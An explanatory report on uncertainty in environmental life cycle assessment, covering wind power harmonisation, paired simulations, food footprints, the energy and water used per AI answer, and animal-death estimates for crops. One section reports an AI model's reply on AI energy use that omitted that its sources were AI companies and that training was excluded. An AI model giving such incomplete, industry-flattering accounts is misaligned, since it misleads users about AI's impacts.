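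Dolan and Heath (2012), in *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Utility-Scale Wind Power*, screened about 240 studies, of which 72 met their standards for quality, transparency and relevance. Those studies yielded 126 estimates, from 1.7 to 81 g per kWh. After harmonisation the estimates ran from 3.0 to 45 g, a 47% narrower range. The width of the middle half of the estimates fell only from 12 to 10 g, and the median fell from 12 to 11 g.

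Harmonisation pulled in the extremes but changed the typical estimates little, and the highest estimate was still 15 times the lowest. Some of the spread it removed may have reflected real differences between sites. Adjusting the capacity factor narrowed the estimates more than any other step, but a turbine on a windy ridge produces more electricity than one in a sheltered valley. If an analyst's 40% capacity factor came from measurements at a windy site, replacing it with 30% discards accurate information about that site. The 47% is therefore at best a rough guide to how much of the spread came from differences in method.

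NLR likewise reports that the medians hardly changed and the variability fell for the other technologies it harmonised. However, Warner (2012), writing about nuclear power for the same project, warns that some known causes of variation are difficult to harmonise because they depend on context or on the consequences of a decision.

The comparison between wind and coal holds despite these differences. NLR puts the central estimates for renewable technologies 400 to 1,000 g per kWh below those for fossil fuels without carbon capture. The full range of published estimates for wind, before harmonisation, spans only 79 g per kWh.

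### Why overlapping ranges can have a certain order

When two products share the same uncertain inputs, the comparison between them can be much more certain than either total. We may therefore know which product is better even if their ranges overlap.

Suppose two bakeries each make a loaf from the same amount of the same wheat. The wheat's footprint is equally likely to be 0.30, 0.40 or 0.50 kg CO2e per loaf. Bakery A adds 0.17 kg and bakery B adds 0.20 kg.

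| Wheat | Loaf A | Loaf B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Loaf A's range is 0.47 to 0.67 kg and loaf B's is 0.50 to 0.70 kg. The ranges overlap almost completely, but A is lower in every row. If an analyst ignored the shared wheat and drew the two totals separately, B would be lower in three of the nine combinations, but those three are impossible because they assign the same wheat two different footprints.

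The general rule is:

variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Covariance measures how much the two totals rise and fall together. In this example the wheat is the only uncertain input, so the two variances and the covariance are all equal, and the difference between the loaves has zero variance.

Even when two products share an input, their ranking can change with the estimate for that input. Suppose bakery B used a tenth less wheat but added 0.21 kg of its own emissions. Loaf B's total would be 0.01 kg higher than loaf A's with the cleanest wheat and 0.01 kg lower with the dirtiest. The weight given to methane can also reverse a ranking, because it affects milk much more than a plant drink.

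Mendoza Beltran (2018), in *Deepening the uncertainty dimension of environmental Life Cycle Assessment*, compared battery, hydrogen and combustion cars, each driven for 150,000 km. The study used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and recalculates the result. In each of 1,000 runs, all three cars got the same values for the inputs they shared. The hydrogen car had a lower ionising radiation impact than the combustion car in every run, even though their results overlapped by 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions.

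Many analysts skip this pairing because it takes a lot of computing. Qin and Suh (2018), in *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions*, explain that a fully paired simulation typically has to solve the equations for the whole database again in each run. The shortcut is to calculate and store each product's distribution once, which risks losing information about what the products share.

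Simulation can also make a doubtful difference look certain. On acidification, the battery and combustion cars in Mendoza Beltran's study each had the lower impact in about half of the runs, yet their average scores differed significantly in a standard test. Such a test checks only whether the averages differ, so with enough runs it will detect any difference, however small. Suppose the average difference between two products is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 10 across runs. After 100 runs the standard error is 10 ÷ √100 = 1, ten times the difference. After a million runs it is 0.01, and the difference looks nearly certain, although the extra runs add no new information about the products.

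Heijungs (2020), in *On the number of Monte Carlo runs in comparative probabilistic LCA*, calls this a fundamental flaw and recommends using no more runs than there are real measurements behind the inputs. To address it, Mendoza Beltran prefers a test that ignores differences below a chosen size. With a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, the test showed no meaningful difference between the battery and combustion cars on acidification.

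### Do rankings survive a change of method?

The cars shared physical inputs, and products can also share methods. An analyst who uses the price rule for one manure system will use it for the others. Cherubini and colleagues' climate results for two of their four systems show why a shared method matters.

| By-product rule | Slurry tanks (kg CO2e) | Digestion with flaring (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
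| Case by case | 3,503 | 3,389 |
| By price | 3,896 | 3,842 |
| By mass | 3,634 | 3,581 |
| Substitution | 4,332 | 4,197 |

Flaring has the lower footprint under every rule, and so does the order of all four systems stay the same, with digestion for energy lowest and composting highest. Cherubini and colleagues then took each system's lowest and highest results across the methods and ran 10,000 simulations with values between the two, apparently drawn separately for each system. Most comparisons came out close to 50:50, and the researchers concluded that the uncertainty was too high to identify a better option.

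That conclusion depends heavily on the separate draws. If somebody draws evenly and separately from the two ranges in the table, flaring is lower only about 64% of the time. Many of the other draws amount to using substitution for one system and the price rule for the other, which no careful analyst would do. Still, Cherubini and colleagues had reason to be cautious, because flaring's advantage is only 1 to 3%, and errors in the farm data, which they didn't simulate, could easily be larger. For nutrient pollution of water, the order does change. Slurry tanks are lowest or tied for lowest under three of the rules, but digestion for energy is 8.4 to 8.5 kg lower than slurry tanks under the price rule.

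LCA researchers haven't agreed on how to test the stability of rankings. Heijungs and Dekker (2022), in *Meta-comparisons*, reviewed around 100 papers, most of which compare LCA methods by applying them to the same products. They found many different statistics in use and little guidance on which to choose. Correlation is among the most popular, but it can mislead. If one method gives three products scores of 1, 2 and 1,000 and another gives them 2, 1 and 1,000, the correlation is almost perfect even though the methods rank the first two products in opposite orders. Someone choosing between those two products needs to know how often the order changes, and by how much.

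### Beef against peas, and chicken against eggs

Poore and Nemecek's broadest comparison is between the lowest-impact animal products and average plant proteins. Low-impact chicken has the lowest emissions of any meat in their data, at 2.4 kg per 100 grams of protein, but that is still higher than average tofu, beans and peas. Low-impact cow's milk has higher emissions than average soy milk, at 1.7 kg per litre compared with 1.0. Grains are an exception if they are counted as a protein source, because they average 2.7 kg per 100 grams of protein.

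There are physical reasons to expect this order to last. Animals turn only part of their feed into food, and growing the feed usually causes more emissions than growing plant protein for people. Cattle also produce methane, and manure adds emissions. Processing, including the treatment of slaughterhouse waste, adds 0.3 to 1.1 kg per 100 grams of protein, compared with an average total footprint of 0.4 kg for peas.

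Beef has a larger climate impact than peas under every reasonable method, even with assumptions that favor beef. Low-impact beef from a beef herd comes to 20 kg, and subtracting 22%, the most that Poore and Nemecek think better pasture management could save, leaves 15.6 kg. Doubling the figure for average peas, as if people could use only half of the protein, gives 0.8 kg. Beef is still nearly 20 times worse. Using a 20-year weight for methane would widen the gap, as would counting the carbon that trees could take up if they grew on the pasture.

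Beef from dairy herds starts lower, at 9.1 kg. On the invented dairy farm, the mass rule made the meat's footprint 4.2 times smaller than the price rule did. Even a cut that large would leave dairy-herd beef at about 2.2 kg, more than five times the figure for average peas.

The ranking of chicken and eggs, by contrast, depends on which producers are compared. Low-impact chicken has slightly lower emissions than low-impact eggs (2.4 kg against 2.6), but average chicken has higher emissions than average eggs (5.7 kg against 4.2). Pairing can't settle this, because the chicken and the eggs usually come from different farms, and a shopper rarely knows which. The ranking of chicken and beans depends on whether the analyst measures emissions or land use. Beans cause far lower emissions, but average land use is about the same (7.1 square metres for chicken and 7.3 for beans), and low-impact chicken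 needs less land than low-impact beans.

An assistant that takes its figure for beef from one website and its figure for beans from another will still correctly rank beef as worse for the climate, because the gap is so large. The gap between chicken and eggs is small enough that differences in the websites' methods could change which ranks worse, so both figures should come from the same dataset.

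### Does harmonising hide real disagreement?

A team that harmonises a set of studies has to choose the common assumptions. A researcher who rejects those assumptions could fairly object that the narrower range of estimates reflects that team's opinion.

The complaint is justified when experts dispute the assumption. Harmonising the corn ethanol studies on either EPA's assumptions or GREET's would bring the estimates closer together, but nobody would know any more about what farmers abroad do when corn prices rise.

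Poore and Nemecek estimate that a worldwide diet without animal products would cut food's emissions by 6.6 billion tonnes of CO2e a year. Vegetation growing back on land no longer needed for farming could remove another 8.1 billion tonnes a year for a century. They report the second figure separately and leave it out of the food footprints. An analyst who includes regrowth would more than double the estimated benefit, to 14.7 billion tonnes a year.

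The complaint is weaker for wind power, because the common assumptions moved the median by only 1 g. Leaving the studies unadjusted wouldn't have been neutral either, since each already contained its own analyst's choices. A reader who saw 16 g in one study and 10 g in another might well have concluded that the second turbine was cleaner, when the analysts had only assumed different amounts of wind.

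Analysts can meet much of the objection by harmonising separately under each defensible assumption and reporting every set of results. Cherubini and colleagues' table of by-product rules does this for pork, and shows that the footprint rises by up to 24% while the climate ranking stays the same. The same treatment of corn ethanol, using Lark and colleagues' land estimate, would show one result above petrol and another below it, which a single harmonised figure would hide.

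## How much energy and water does one AI answer use?

A short answer from a chatbot probably uses about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for a little under two minutes. A long piece of reasoning uses several watt-hours, and a programming job given to an AI agent can use more than a hundred. People often ask assistants about these figures, and the companies that make the assistants have an interest in the reply and produced much of the evidence.

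*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates of the energy AI uses for various tasks and records what each one includes. Even after Bahi adjusted them to include the same things, the 33 estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. The lowest is for a small open model, and the highest dates from 2023.

### How 3 watt-hours reached the newspapers

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the familiar figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request to a calculation that appeared in print in October 2023. The calculation multiplied the energy used by an average Google search, which Google had put at 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh) in a 2009 blog post, by ten. The multiplier came from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword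 search.

Nobody had measured ChatGPT's energy use. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or with Microsoft, which supplied the computing power. He was also talking about cost, which includes much more than electricity. The search figure was 14 years old by then and described a simpler kind of search engine.

Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or said that ChatGPT used ten times as much energy as a search, and another 22 gave some other precise figure. None of these 75 articles mentioned any uncertainty or cited a source. Only five of the 100 called for caution.

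### What the newer estimates count

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) work for Google, which gave them access that outsiders lack. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, they metered the machines that serve the Gemini app and divided the energy by the number of prompts. They report that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 Wh for AI chips, 0.06 Wh for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 Wh for machines idling in reserve, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overhead.

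They also calculated 0.10 Wh using the narrower boundary that earlier studies had used. This figure counts only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. Neither figure includes training, the networks outside the data centre or the user's device. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) adds that the analysis doesn't cover requests for images or video.

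Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median of 0.24 Wh per prompt in an unusual way. They ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose a median because a few very demanding prompts would raise a mean. The figure is therefore a fair description of an ordinary prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total energy consumption.

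OpenAI has published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, quoted by Willison (2025), that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours". Altman didn't say what the average covers or how it was calculated.

Epoch AI, a research group outside OpenAI, estimated in *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025) that an answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, uses about 0.3 Wh. It based the estimate on how much calculation an answer takes and how much power the chips draw, assuming an answer of 500 tokens, the short chunks of text that language models read and write. The estimate rises to about 2.5 Wh when a user pastes in a long magazine article, and to almost 40 Wh for 200 pages of text.

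Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, also built a model. All of them are Microsoft employees. They simulated large open models on servers with eight or ten Nvidia H100 chips, using roughly this formula:

energy per answer (Wh) = overhead × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

Suppose a server draws 7.14 kW, cooling and other overhead add 20%, and the server produces 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. A 300-token answer then takes 1.2 × 7.14 × 300 ÷ (2,300 × 3.6) = 0.31 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of such inputs and got a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before replying, the researchers assumed a median of 5,000 tokens and got 3.91 Wh.

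The speed in this formula depends on how many requests a server handles at once, which explains many of the high estimates. The AI Energy Score benchmark tested Llama 3.1 70B with one request at a time. After adjusting for number format, Oviedo and colleagues put its result at 1.01 Wh per answer. Two other teams measured the same model under realistic loads and got the equivalent of 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. Commercial services have a strong incentive to handle many requests at once, because the requests then share the server's energy use.

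| Estimate | Wh per answer | Method | Workload | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 | Measured | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Training, outside networks, user's device |
| Elsworth and colleagues, narrow boundary | 0.10 | Measured | Gemini text prompts in the most efficient data centres | Also processors, memory, idle machines, cooling |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | Not stated | "Average" ChatGPT query | Not stated |
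| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Modelled | GPT-4o, 500 tokens of output | Training |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary | 0.31 | Modelled | Large open models, 300 tokens | Training, idle machines, use of other software |
| Oviedo and colleagues, reasoning | 3.91 | Modelled | Large open models, 5,000 tokens | Also the slowdown that very long outputs cause |

Bahi finds that five estimates for ordinary chat on a mainstream service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, a factor of only 1.8. One of the five, by Jegham and colleagues, infers GPT-4o's energy use from how fast it responds. Adding modelled figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning raises the factor to 4. Bahi recommends the middle value of these seven, 0.34 Wh, which is OpenAI's own number and the only one with no published method. The choice does little harm because the values on either side are close, but 0.34 is only precise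 enough to report as "about a third of a watt-hour".

### Why agents use so much more

An AI agent plans a job, runs commands, reads the results and tries again, so one request can lead to dozens of calls to the model. Bahi found no company that had published measurements for its agents by October 2026. The best-documented estimate comes from Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, who logged eight weeks of his own use of the programming agent Claude Code and described the results in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, 2026). He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

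The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an estimate. About 96% of the tokens were "cache reads", in which the agent rereads text it has already processed. Hausfather assumed that rereading a token takes a tenth of the energy of reading a new one, because Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, charges about a tenth as much for it. For the other tokens, he used 0.32 Wh per thousand new input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens. These figures come from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed.

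His total is easy to check roughly:

| Tokens | Number | Wh per 1,000 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3.07 billion | 0.032 | 98 kWh |
| New input | 115 million | 0.32 | 37 kWh |
| Output | 13 million | 0.96 | 12 kWh |
| Total, with 10% overhead | 3.2 billion | | 162 kWh |

The total falls to about 65 kWh if rereading takes 1% of the energy of reading new text, and rises to about 325 kWh if it takes 25%. This ratio, which no company discloses, therefore accounts for nearly all of Hausfather's range.

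Bistline and colleagues derived the factors from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming a prompt length of about 500 tokens, because Google hadn't published the real length. If the true length were 1,000 tokens, the factors would halve, and so would this estimate for Claude Code. Hausfather also tried two other sets of factors, and all the results fell between roughly 70 and 330 kWh.

He is a heavy user, and other agent tasks need far less energy. For agents that run much smaller models on people's own devices, *AgentStop* (2026) reports about 3 Wh for a failed programming task and 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt to answer a question from the web. Parolari (2026), in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros*, describes a study from the Korean university KAIST in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot. An assistant can't sensibly give one figure for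 "an agent task", but it can say that a long programming job may use as much electricity as several hundred short chats.

### Water at the data centre and at the power plant

Google's data centres evaporate an average of 1.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use. Elsworth and colleagues multiply this by the energy a prompt uses, excluding overhead, and report 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops. Altman's figure for ChatGPT is 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 millilitres, and he again gives no method.

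Other published figures for water are around a hundred times higher. Elsworth and colleagues cite an assessment by the French company Mistral AI of 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text. They also cite Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, used half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each.

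Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, points out that Google leaves out the water that power plants use. Many plants evaporate water for cooling, so the omission matters, but it can't account for most of the gap between Google's figure and 45 millilitres. If power plants evaporate 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, a 0.24 Wh prompt adds 0.72 millilitres to Google's figure, for a total of about 1 millilitre. The total would reach 45 millilitres only if the plants evaporated about 186 litres per kilowatt-hour.

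The energy per answer probably explains more. At the same illustrative rate, plus Google's 1.15 litres for cooling, 10 to 50 millilitres would correspond to 2.4 to 12 Wh. That is much more electricity than a short answer now seems to need, though it may have been reasonable for GPT-3. Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres is harder to explain. It comes from a life cycle assessment, which can include water used to make the hardware. The company hasn't published the electricity per answer, so outsiders can't work out how much of the total comes from each stage.

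Someone worried about a local river needs to know where the data centre is, because a national average doesn't show whether a particular site saves water or electricity at the expense of the other. Google uses water for cooling partly because it saves electricity, but it says that new data centres in places short of water will normally use air cooling instead.

### Purchased clean energy or the local grid?

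Google reports 0.03 grams of CO2e for the median prompt. This figure uses market-based accounting, which takes account of the clean electricity Google buys. In 2024, the grids that supplied its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google subtracted 251 grams for the clean energy it had bought, leaving 94 grams.

| Method | Electricity (g CO2e) | Hardware and other (g CO2e) | Total (g CO2e) |
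|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased energy | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Local grid | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The same prompt therefore has about three times the footprint by the local-grid method as by the purchased-energy method. The difference can be much larger. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.3 model emitted 11,390 tonnes by the local-grid method and zero by the purchased-energy method.

Supporters of counting purchases argue that companies have less reason to buy clean power if they get no credit for it. Critics can answer that a solar contract in one region doesn't stop a gas plant from supplying a data centre in another, especially at night. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. An assistant that compares a chatbot with a kettle should use the local-grid figure for the chatbot, because it will almost certainly use the grid average for the kettle.

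Both methods are attributional, and the power that companies add for new data centres may be dirtier than average. Bistline and colleagues report that about 30% of planned American data centre capacity is meant to have on-site power generation, and that gas would supply nearly three quarters of that power.

### How much of the training belongs to one answer?

A company trains a model once and then uses it to answer billions of questions. Analysts assign each answer a share of the training emissions by dividing them by all the tokens the model will process in its lifetime. Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and 100 trillion tokens, which gives 0.1 g per thousand tokens. The share for a 500-token exchange is then 0.05 g, compared with 0.083 g for the electricity of a Gemini prompt on the local grid. If the model processed only 10 trillion tokens before the company replaced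 it, the exchange's share would be 0.5 g and would exceed its other emissions.

No company discloses how many tokens a leading model processes over its lifetime. For an example firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI, Bistline and colleagues find that training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on the number assumed. Analysts also have to decide what counts as training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used for development.

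A company calculating its footprint should include this share, but someone deciding whether to send one more message can mostly ignore it because the model already exists. However, steady growth in demand does encourage companies to train the next model.

### An assistant explains its own industry

Global Footprint Network, best known for estimating humanity's ecological footprint, asked several AI models how much electricity its own use of AI consumes. Its *Digging Deeper* (2026) reproduces one assistant's replies. The document doesn't name the assistant, but comments about what ChatGPT displays to users suggest it was ChatGPT.

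The user had noticed that assistants gave 0.24 to 0.34 Wh per query, while a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries in *Joule* seemed to imply 10 to 20 times more. The assistant replied that the figures could be reconciled, explaining that de Vries had divided another firm's estimate of the electricity ChatGPT's servers used, 564 megawatt-hours a day, by an estimated 195 million daily requests. That gives 2.9 Wh per request, close to the result of Hennessy's multiplication. The estimate also assumed older chips, less efficient serving, and about 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per request, far more than in an ordinary chat.

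This is a good explanation, and much of the reply goes against the industry's interest. The assistant recommended estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 Wh for an ordinary query, mostly above the companies' own figures, and 2 to 7 Wh for a reasoning query. It warned that Google's figure is a median and that nobody should present 0.3 Wh as the energy use of AI in general. It added that total demand could more than double if a tenth of queries became long reasoning queries.

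But the assistant relied heavily on "a 2026 paper in *Joule*" without mentioning that everyone who wrote it works for Microsoft. The paper is the published version of the study by Oviedo and colleagues, who declare this. The assistant also presented the journal as having corrected its own earlier figure, which made the new estimate sound more neutral than it was. It listed Altman's 0.34 Wh as supporting evidence without saying that OpenAI has published no method. It also didn't tell the user that its figures per query and per month leave out training.

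It also gave 10 to 40 Wh or more for very long reasoning and agent tasks, in the same month that Hausfather published his estimate of 150 Wh. For an organisation that budgets 2 kWh a month, the figure for long tasks matters more than the dispute about short queries. That budget covers about 6,700 short answers at 0.3 Wh each, but only about 13 agent tasks at 150 Wh each.

Global Footprint Network doubled the models' estimates to allow for training. It gives no calculation for the factor of two, but the factor is reasonable because it makes training half of the total, which is within the 32 to 56% that Bistline and colleagues found for emissions. The organisation also suspected a "potential bias toward lower estimates" because the academic literature contained higher figures, citing de Vries as an example. The suspicion is fair, given who makes the assistants, but de Vries's figure is weak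 evidence for it because the assistant had good reasons for rejecting that figure.

The assistant could have dealt with most of this by adding one sentence saying that three of its four figures came from companies that sell AI, probably including its own maker. A doctor who recommends a drug is expected to disclose being paid by its manufacturer, even if the drug works.

### Has energy use fallen, or are the estimates biased?

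Three of the figures in the assistant's list came from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the fourth came from Epoch AI. Three of the five estimates that Bahi calls independent also come from those three companies. Their methods differ, so their agreement is some evidence, but all three companies benefit from a low number. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* also observes that the figures seem to converge around 0.3 Wh, and criticises the companies for their lack of openness. Summaries like these repeat the same few estimates, so they don't add to the evidence.

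Companies can also keep embarrassing figures private, and Hausfather notes that Anthropic has released no figures per prompt or per token. But AI companies pay for their electricity, so they have a strong reason to reduce their use as well as to play it down. Some critics have commercial interests too. Luccioni works for Hugging Face and Gamazaychikov for Salesforce, both of which sell AI services.

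The best reason to believe the low figures is that people can test open models without the companies' help. Oviedo and colleagues cite two outside measurements of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, that both come to 0.21 Wh per answer after adjustment. Most measurements of this kind count only the energy used by the chips, so the full figure would be somewhat higher but still far below 3 Wh.

Google's claim about progress is harder to assess. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. (Bistline and colleagues misquote this as 47-fold, which is the fall in emissions from purchased electricity.) Google's own figures therefore imply that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024 (0.24 × 33), more than the 3 Wh that critics now call exaggerated for ChatGPT.

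Some of the fall could come from Google's unusual median. For example, a service might have a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. If the large model serves 51% of prompts, the median is 5 Wh. If its share drops to 49%, the median falls 25-fold to 0.2 Wh, while the mean falls only from 2.65 to 2.55 Wh. Google attributes most of the improvement to better models and may well be right, but outsiders can't check this unless it publishes the mean.

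A lower mean use per answer would be evidence of a real fall if the task and measurement boundary were the same and the answers were at least as good. If independent engineers metered a commercial service and found much more energy per answer than its owner reports, that would be evidence of bias in the company's figures. It wouldn't show that an assistant is biased, because an assistant can repeat a company's low figure in good faith. An assistant's tendency to underestimate AI's impacts more than those of other industries, when the evidence is equally good, would be evidence of bias in the assistant.

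## What changes when the number depends on moral judgements?

Several well-known impact estimates mix facts and values, including animal deaths per calorie, the social cost of carbon and the cost of saving a life. Even someone who watched every wheat field in the country day and night couldn't settle how many animal deaths a loaf of bread causes, because people disagree about whether to count a mouse that an owl catches after the harvest, or an aphid that dies from a pesticide. By contrast, an engineer with full access to a data centre could settle most of the dispute about how much electricity a chatbot's answer uses.

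### How many animals does a field of crops kill?

Steven Davis, an animal scientist at Oregon State University, pointed out that farm machinery and pesticides kill wild animals, and concluded that a diet with grass-fed beef and milk would kill fewer animals than a vegan one. Davis (2001), in *Least Harm Principle suggests humans should eat beef, lamb, dairy*, assumed 10 deaths a year per hectare of corn or soya and half as many per hectare of pasture. The better-known 2003 version of the argument uses 15 instead of 10.

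Lamey's *Food Fight! Davis vs. Regan on the ethics of eating beef* traces Davis's figure of 15 animal deaths per hectare of cropland each year to two studies. In one, 52% of wood mice in English grain fields died around harvest, and in the other, sugarcane harvesting in Hawaii killed 77% of rats. Davis settled on 60% and multiplied it by 25 mice per hectare, the density in the English fields. At that rate, 1.8 billion animals would die each year if all 120 million hectares of American cropland grew plant food. If half of that land became pasture, with 7.5 deaths per hectare, the total would be 1.35 billion. Doubling the number of cattle slaughtered would raise that only to 1.424 billion.

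Davis gave both systems the same land without asking how many people each would feed. Matheny (2003), in *Least Harm*, objected that the comparison should be per person. Lamey reports Matheny's figures, which keep Davis's death rates but count the land needed for the same amount of protein:

| Food | Hectares for 1,000 kg of protein | Deaths per hectare | Deaths per 20 kg of protein |
|---|---|---|---|
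| Soya and corn | 1 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Grass-fed dairy | 2.6 | 7.5 | 0.39 |
| Grass-fed beef | 10 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

To get the 20 kg or so of protein an adult needs each year, the vegan kills the fewest wild animals and the beef eater kills five times as many. Beef would kill as few as the vegan diet if 1.5 animals died per hectare of pasture instead of 7.5. The true figure could be that low, because Davis had no data for pasture and assumed the 7.5. This is still a factual dispute, which somebody could settle by measuring deaths on pasture.

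The death rate for the English mice depends on whether farmers are responsible for mice that predators kill after the harvest. The combine harvester killed one of 33 mice wearing radio collars. About half of the rest disappeared within a week, and the researchers concluded that owls and weasels had taken them once the crop no longer hid them. If farmers are responsible only for the mice their machines hit, the death rate falls from 52% to 3%, or 0.75 mice per hectare. Lamey argues that Davis has to accept this lower figure because Davis was arguing against the philosopher Tom Regan, who holds that predators do no wrong. But one could reply that the farmer exposed the mice to these predators by harvesting the crop.

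In *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, Fischer and Lamey (2018) collected the evidence on animal deaths in crop farming and found very little. Three studies document at most 31 deaths from farm machinery. Researchers in Argentina found that grass mice mostly moved to the field edges at harvest and didn't die in greater numbers. The highest estimate Fischer and Lamey discuss comes from Michael Archer, who calculated that Australian grain farmers poison 100 mice per hectare a year. Averaging Archer's figure with Davis's 15 gives 57.5 deaths per hectare, or 7.3 billion a year on harvested American cropland. Fischer and Lamey consider this clearly too high. If they don't count animals killed by predators and they correct Archer's errors, they get about one death per hectare, or 127.5 million a year.

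But Fischer and Lamey seem to correct Archer's figure too far. Archer assumed that a mouse plague brings 500 mice per hectare, that poison kills 80% of them, and that every field has a plague once in four years, which gives 100 deaths per hectare a year (500 × 0.8 ÷ 4). Fischer and Lamey reply that plagues reach at most 2.3% of Australia's grain land in a year, and they take 2.3% of 55 deaths to get 1.27 per hectare. But on Archer's assumptions, poison would kill 400 mice per hectare in a plague year, and 2.3% of 400 is 9.2. Averaging that with 0.75 gives about five deaths per hectare, a level at which they think some arguments against veganism might still have promise. If plagues reach only 100,000 hectares a year, the low end of their source's range, the average is 1.3.

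Counting insects matters far more than any of this. Fischer and Lamey start from 200 million insects per hectare and suppose that one in 100 is a candidate for sentience, that each candidate has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that pesticides kill a tenth of them. That adds 20,000 deaths per hectare. The table below converts several counts to deaths per calorie for an invented wheat field that yields 10 million food calories per hectare.

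| What counts as a death | Per hectare | Per million calories |
|---|---|---|
| Mice hit by the combine | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Davis's 2003 estimate | 15 | 1.5 |
| Average of Davis and Archer | 57.5 | 5.75 |
| Insects, on the guesses above | 20,000 | 2,000 |

VegNews' *Deaths Per Calorie* gives 3,000 calories of meat per broiler chicken, 20,625 calories of eggs per laying hen and 17.6 million calories of milk per dairy cow. That is 333 chickens, 48 hens or 0.06 cows per million calories. Hatcheries usually kill the male chicks of laying breeds, and counting one chick per hen would double the figure for eggs.

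Counting insects makes wheat look worse than chicken only because the 333 figure leaves out the chicken's feed. A chicken eats more calories than its meat supplies, so if farmers grow feed and bread wheat in the same way, chicken causes more insect deaths per calorie than bread does, as well as the deaths of the chickens. People therefore don't need to decide whether insects matter to choose between bread and chicken, but they might need to when choosing between bread and grass-fed beef, because pasture usually gets less insecticide.

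People who agree on the count could still disagree about its moral significance. Davis treats accidental and deliberate killing alike because "dead is dead", whereas Lamey likens the difference to the one between manslaughter and murder. The view on Reducing Suffering, a website about wild animals, is that smaller populations of wild vertebrates are good overall, even though harvesting kills animals painfully. On that view, a field that supports fewer mice could be an improvement.

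### Weighing a chicken against a human

A count of deaths also gives a mouse and a cow the same weight. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate how much different animals can feel, using a measure called "welfare range". This is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, relative to the same difference for a human. If a chicken's welfare range is 0.332, the difference between its best and worst states is about a third as large as a human's.

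Nobody can measure intensity directly, so the researchers searched the literature for more than 90 traits that might indicate it, such as parental care and the ability to abandon a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. They ran the results through several models and used simulations to get a distribution for each of 11 species. Then they adjusted for how fast an animal may experience time and the probability that it is sentient.

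| Species | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |

The width of these ranges matters in practice. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which moving a hen from a cage to a cage-free barn improves its life by a quarter of the negative half of its welfare range. On the median estimate, keeping 12 hens cage-free for a year is worth one year of healthy human life (1 ÷ (0.332 × 0.25) = 12). The number of hens needed is five at the 95th percentile and 2,000 at the 5th.

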